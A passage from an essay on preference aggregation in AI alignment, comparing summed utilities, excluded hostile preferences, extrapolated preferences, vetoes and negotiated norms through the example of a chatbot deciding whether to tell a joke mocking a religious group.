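Instead of merging everyone's comparisons, developers could leave out hostile preferences when adding up utilities, or give the people at risk a veto. They could also use extrapolated preferences, the ones people would have if they were wiser. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested in 2004 that a system should act to the extent that different people's extrapolated preferences agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that AI systems instead follow norms that people could agree on for each system's role.

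We can compare these proposals using a third version of the example, in which X is much funnier. Each of the seventy gains 5, none of them is hostile, and the total rises by 350 − 300 = 50.

| Method | Seventy mildly amused | Forty of them hostile | Much funnier joke | Who decides what counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on comparisons | X | X | X | Whoever recruits the raters and picks the answers |
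| Sum of all utilities | Y | X | X | Whoever sets the scale for comparing people |
| Sum without hostile preferences | Y | Y | X | Whoever defines hostility |
| Extrapolated preferences | Probably Y | Y, if the hostility fades | Unclear | Whoever specifies the extrapolation |
| Veto for the people mocked | Y | Y | Y | Whoever hands out the vetoes |
| Agreed norms | Probably Y | Y, if malice is no ground for objecting | Probably Y | Whoever sets the terms of agreement |

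Adding up preferences after excluding the hostile ones comes closest to preference utilitarianism. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding utilities but doesn't determine whose preferences to include. In practice, developers start making that choice when they recruit contractors. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors reflects an implicit rule for combining their preferences, "not society's preferences". If the developers had recruited three members of the religious group rather than thirty, X's lead would have been 3.1 instead of 0.85.

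The result also depends on what raters are asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers often ask which reply is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which one raters would like to receive. A rater who enjoys X may still report that Y is less harmful. This could protect the thirty, but the number of raters who call a joke harmful doesn't measure how much harm it does. If most raters don't notice a certain type of prejudice, the system will learn to fail to detect it too.

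Even if recruitment is fair and people answer honestly, the much funnier joke has the higher total, because the distress of the thirty is only a side-effect harm.

#### Extrapolated preferences

Extrapolation would help if the forty's hostility depended on false rumours, but it wouldn't make the ideally consistent Caligula any kinder. Requiring people's wishes to agree keeps him from getting his way by himself, but if the system acts only when everyone agrees, he can block a policy that protects his victims. If broad agreement is enough, someone has to decide how broad it must be. The same person presumably has to decide how much people should learn, in what order, and whether to remove their cruelty before the extrapolation or wait to see whether it disappears. Those decisions could determine the result, and the people affected couldn't easily check it, since nobody alive has the extrapolated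 preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to put the idea into practice.

#### Rights and vetoes

A veto for the thirty would block X in all three versions of the example without any investigation of motives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a veto of this kind for copyright holders. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that copies published short stories, but the stories' owners could reasonably refuse. The veto gives a sensible result here by assuming that the stories belong to them, and a preference utilitarian would first have to justify that rule of ownership.

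Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention basing the decision on the person who objects most strongly. This works badly with the prude, who may object very strongly to what Ms B reads. It also encourages people to exaggerate, because only the strongest objection counts.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a technical version of this caution by training reward models that estimate a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score. Half of the training comparisons favoured helpful replies and half favoured harmless ones. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies, an ordinary model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that judged each reply by the bottom 1% of its range made this mistake 13% of the time. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with the ordinary model's 68%. This is a good way to handle replies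 that are helpful but dangerous. But if the range reflects different people's opinions, a few people who hate a minority could use this method to block harmless stories about that minority's weddings.

Someone therefore has to decide which objections carry a veto, and on which subjects. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) conclude from a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow that ranking rules can't avoid this issue entirely. If a rule uses only people's rankings, respects unanimity, and ignores other answers when ranking A and B, it must make one person a dictator. To avoid both dictators and vetoes, developers have to let other answers matter, as they do when clumsy versions of Y help Y win. Limited vetoes may be better than that, but Sen's paradox shows that they can conflict with what everyone prefers.

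### Norms that people could agree on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should not aim to satisfy everyone's combined preferences. They argue that nobody could compute the best outcome for all of humanity, that companies have little incentive to build an impartial system, and that a system that tried to plan for everyone would concentrate power dangerously. They would rather have many systems, each following standards suited to its job. For example, a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user while avoiding harm to others, perhaps trying to dissuade a user who wants to hurt someone in anger.

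People should negotiate these standards, and they can do so without agreeing on how to compare everyone's utility. The seventy and the thirty might never agree on how bad it is to be mocked, but they could still settle on a rule that a general-purpose assistant doesn't mock people for their religion, while a comedy app may do so if its users ask. This is surely easier than measuring every gain and loss. Where an AI system hardly affects outsiders, different groups can use different systems and leave the disagreement unresolved.

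Much depends on what makes an agreement fair, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe two possibilities. An agreement might be fair because everybody benefits compared with a fair starting point, or because a developer can justify the rule to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject.

Hostility can be an advantage in ordinary bargaining. The forty enjoy the distress of the thirty, so they could demand something in return for giving up the joke, and their threat to keep telling it would be believable. Bargaining from a fair starting point, where nobody may hurt the thirty for fun, would remove this advantage. But whoever chose that starting point would already have decided that the hostile preference doesn't count. The test of reasonable rejection also excludes the hostile preference, if enjoying someone's distress is an unreasonable ground for rejecting a rule.

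Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when people can't agree, systems could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on. This saves time and could protect people who aren't present, such as Ann's sister. But someone has to work out what people would have agreed to, and that person has much the same power as someone who extrapolates their preferences.

A preference theorist can reply that this proposal depends on preferences too. People agree to a norm because they prefer living under it to living without it, and a hypothetical agreement is a guess about what they would prefer in better circumstances. She could also reach many of the same norms by asking, as Harsanyi does, which public rules would best satisfy preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that someone might defend their approach on similar grounds. They base it on fair agreement instead because they doubt that people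 will ever accept a single scale for ranking all outcomes. They also think preferences are products of people's values and reasons, and are therefore evidence about what matters rather than what matters in itself.

The reply is convincing about actual bargains, since people wouldn't make them if they had no preferences, but it is less convincing about reasonable rejection. Both the hostile raters and the thirty have preferences about the rule, yet only one side's reasons count as good under the test, and preferences alone can't explain why. But a preference theorist who leaves out hostile preferences because everyone matters equally has made a similar judgement, so she is in a poor position to object to this one.

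People who hold the two views can still disagree about the much funnier joke. Someone who adds up the gains and losses gets a total of 50 and approves of X, unless a public rule against such jokes would do more good. Someone who asks what each person could reasonably reject may compare individual complaints without adding them. A member of the religious group would lose 10 if the chatbot told X, and no one would lose more than 5 if it told Y. On that comparison, the chatbot should tell Y, even if X would amuse seven million people rather than seventy.
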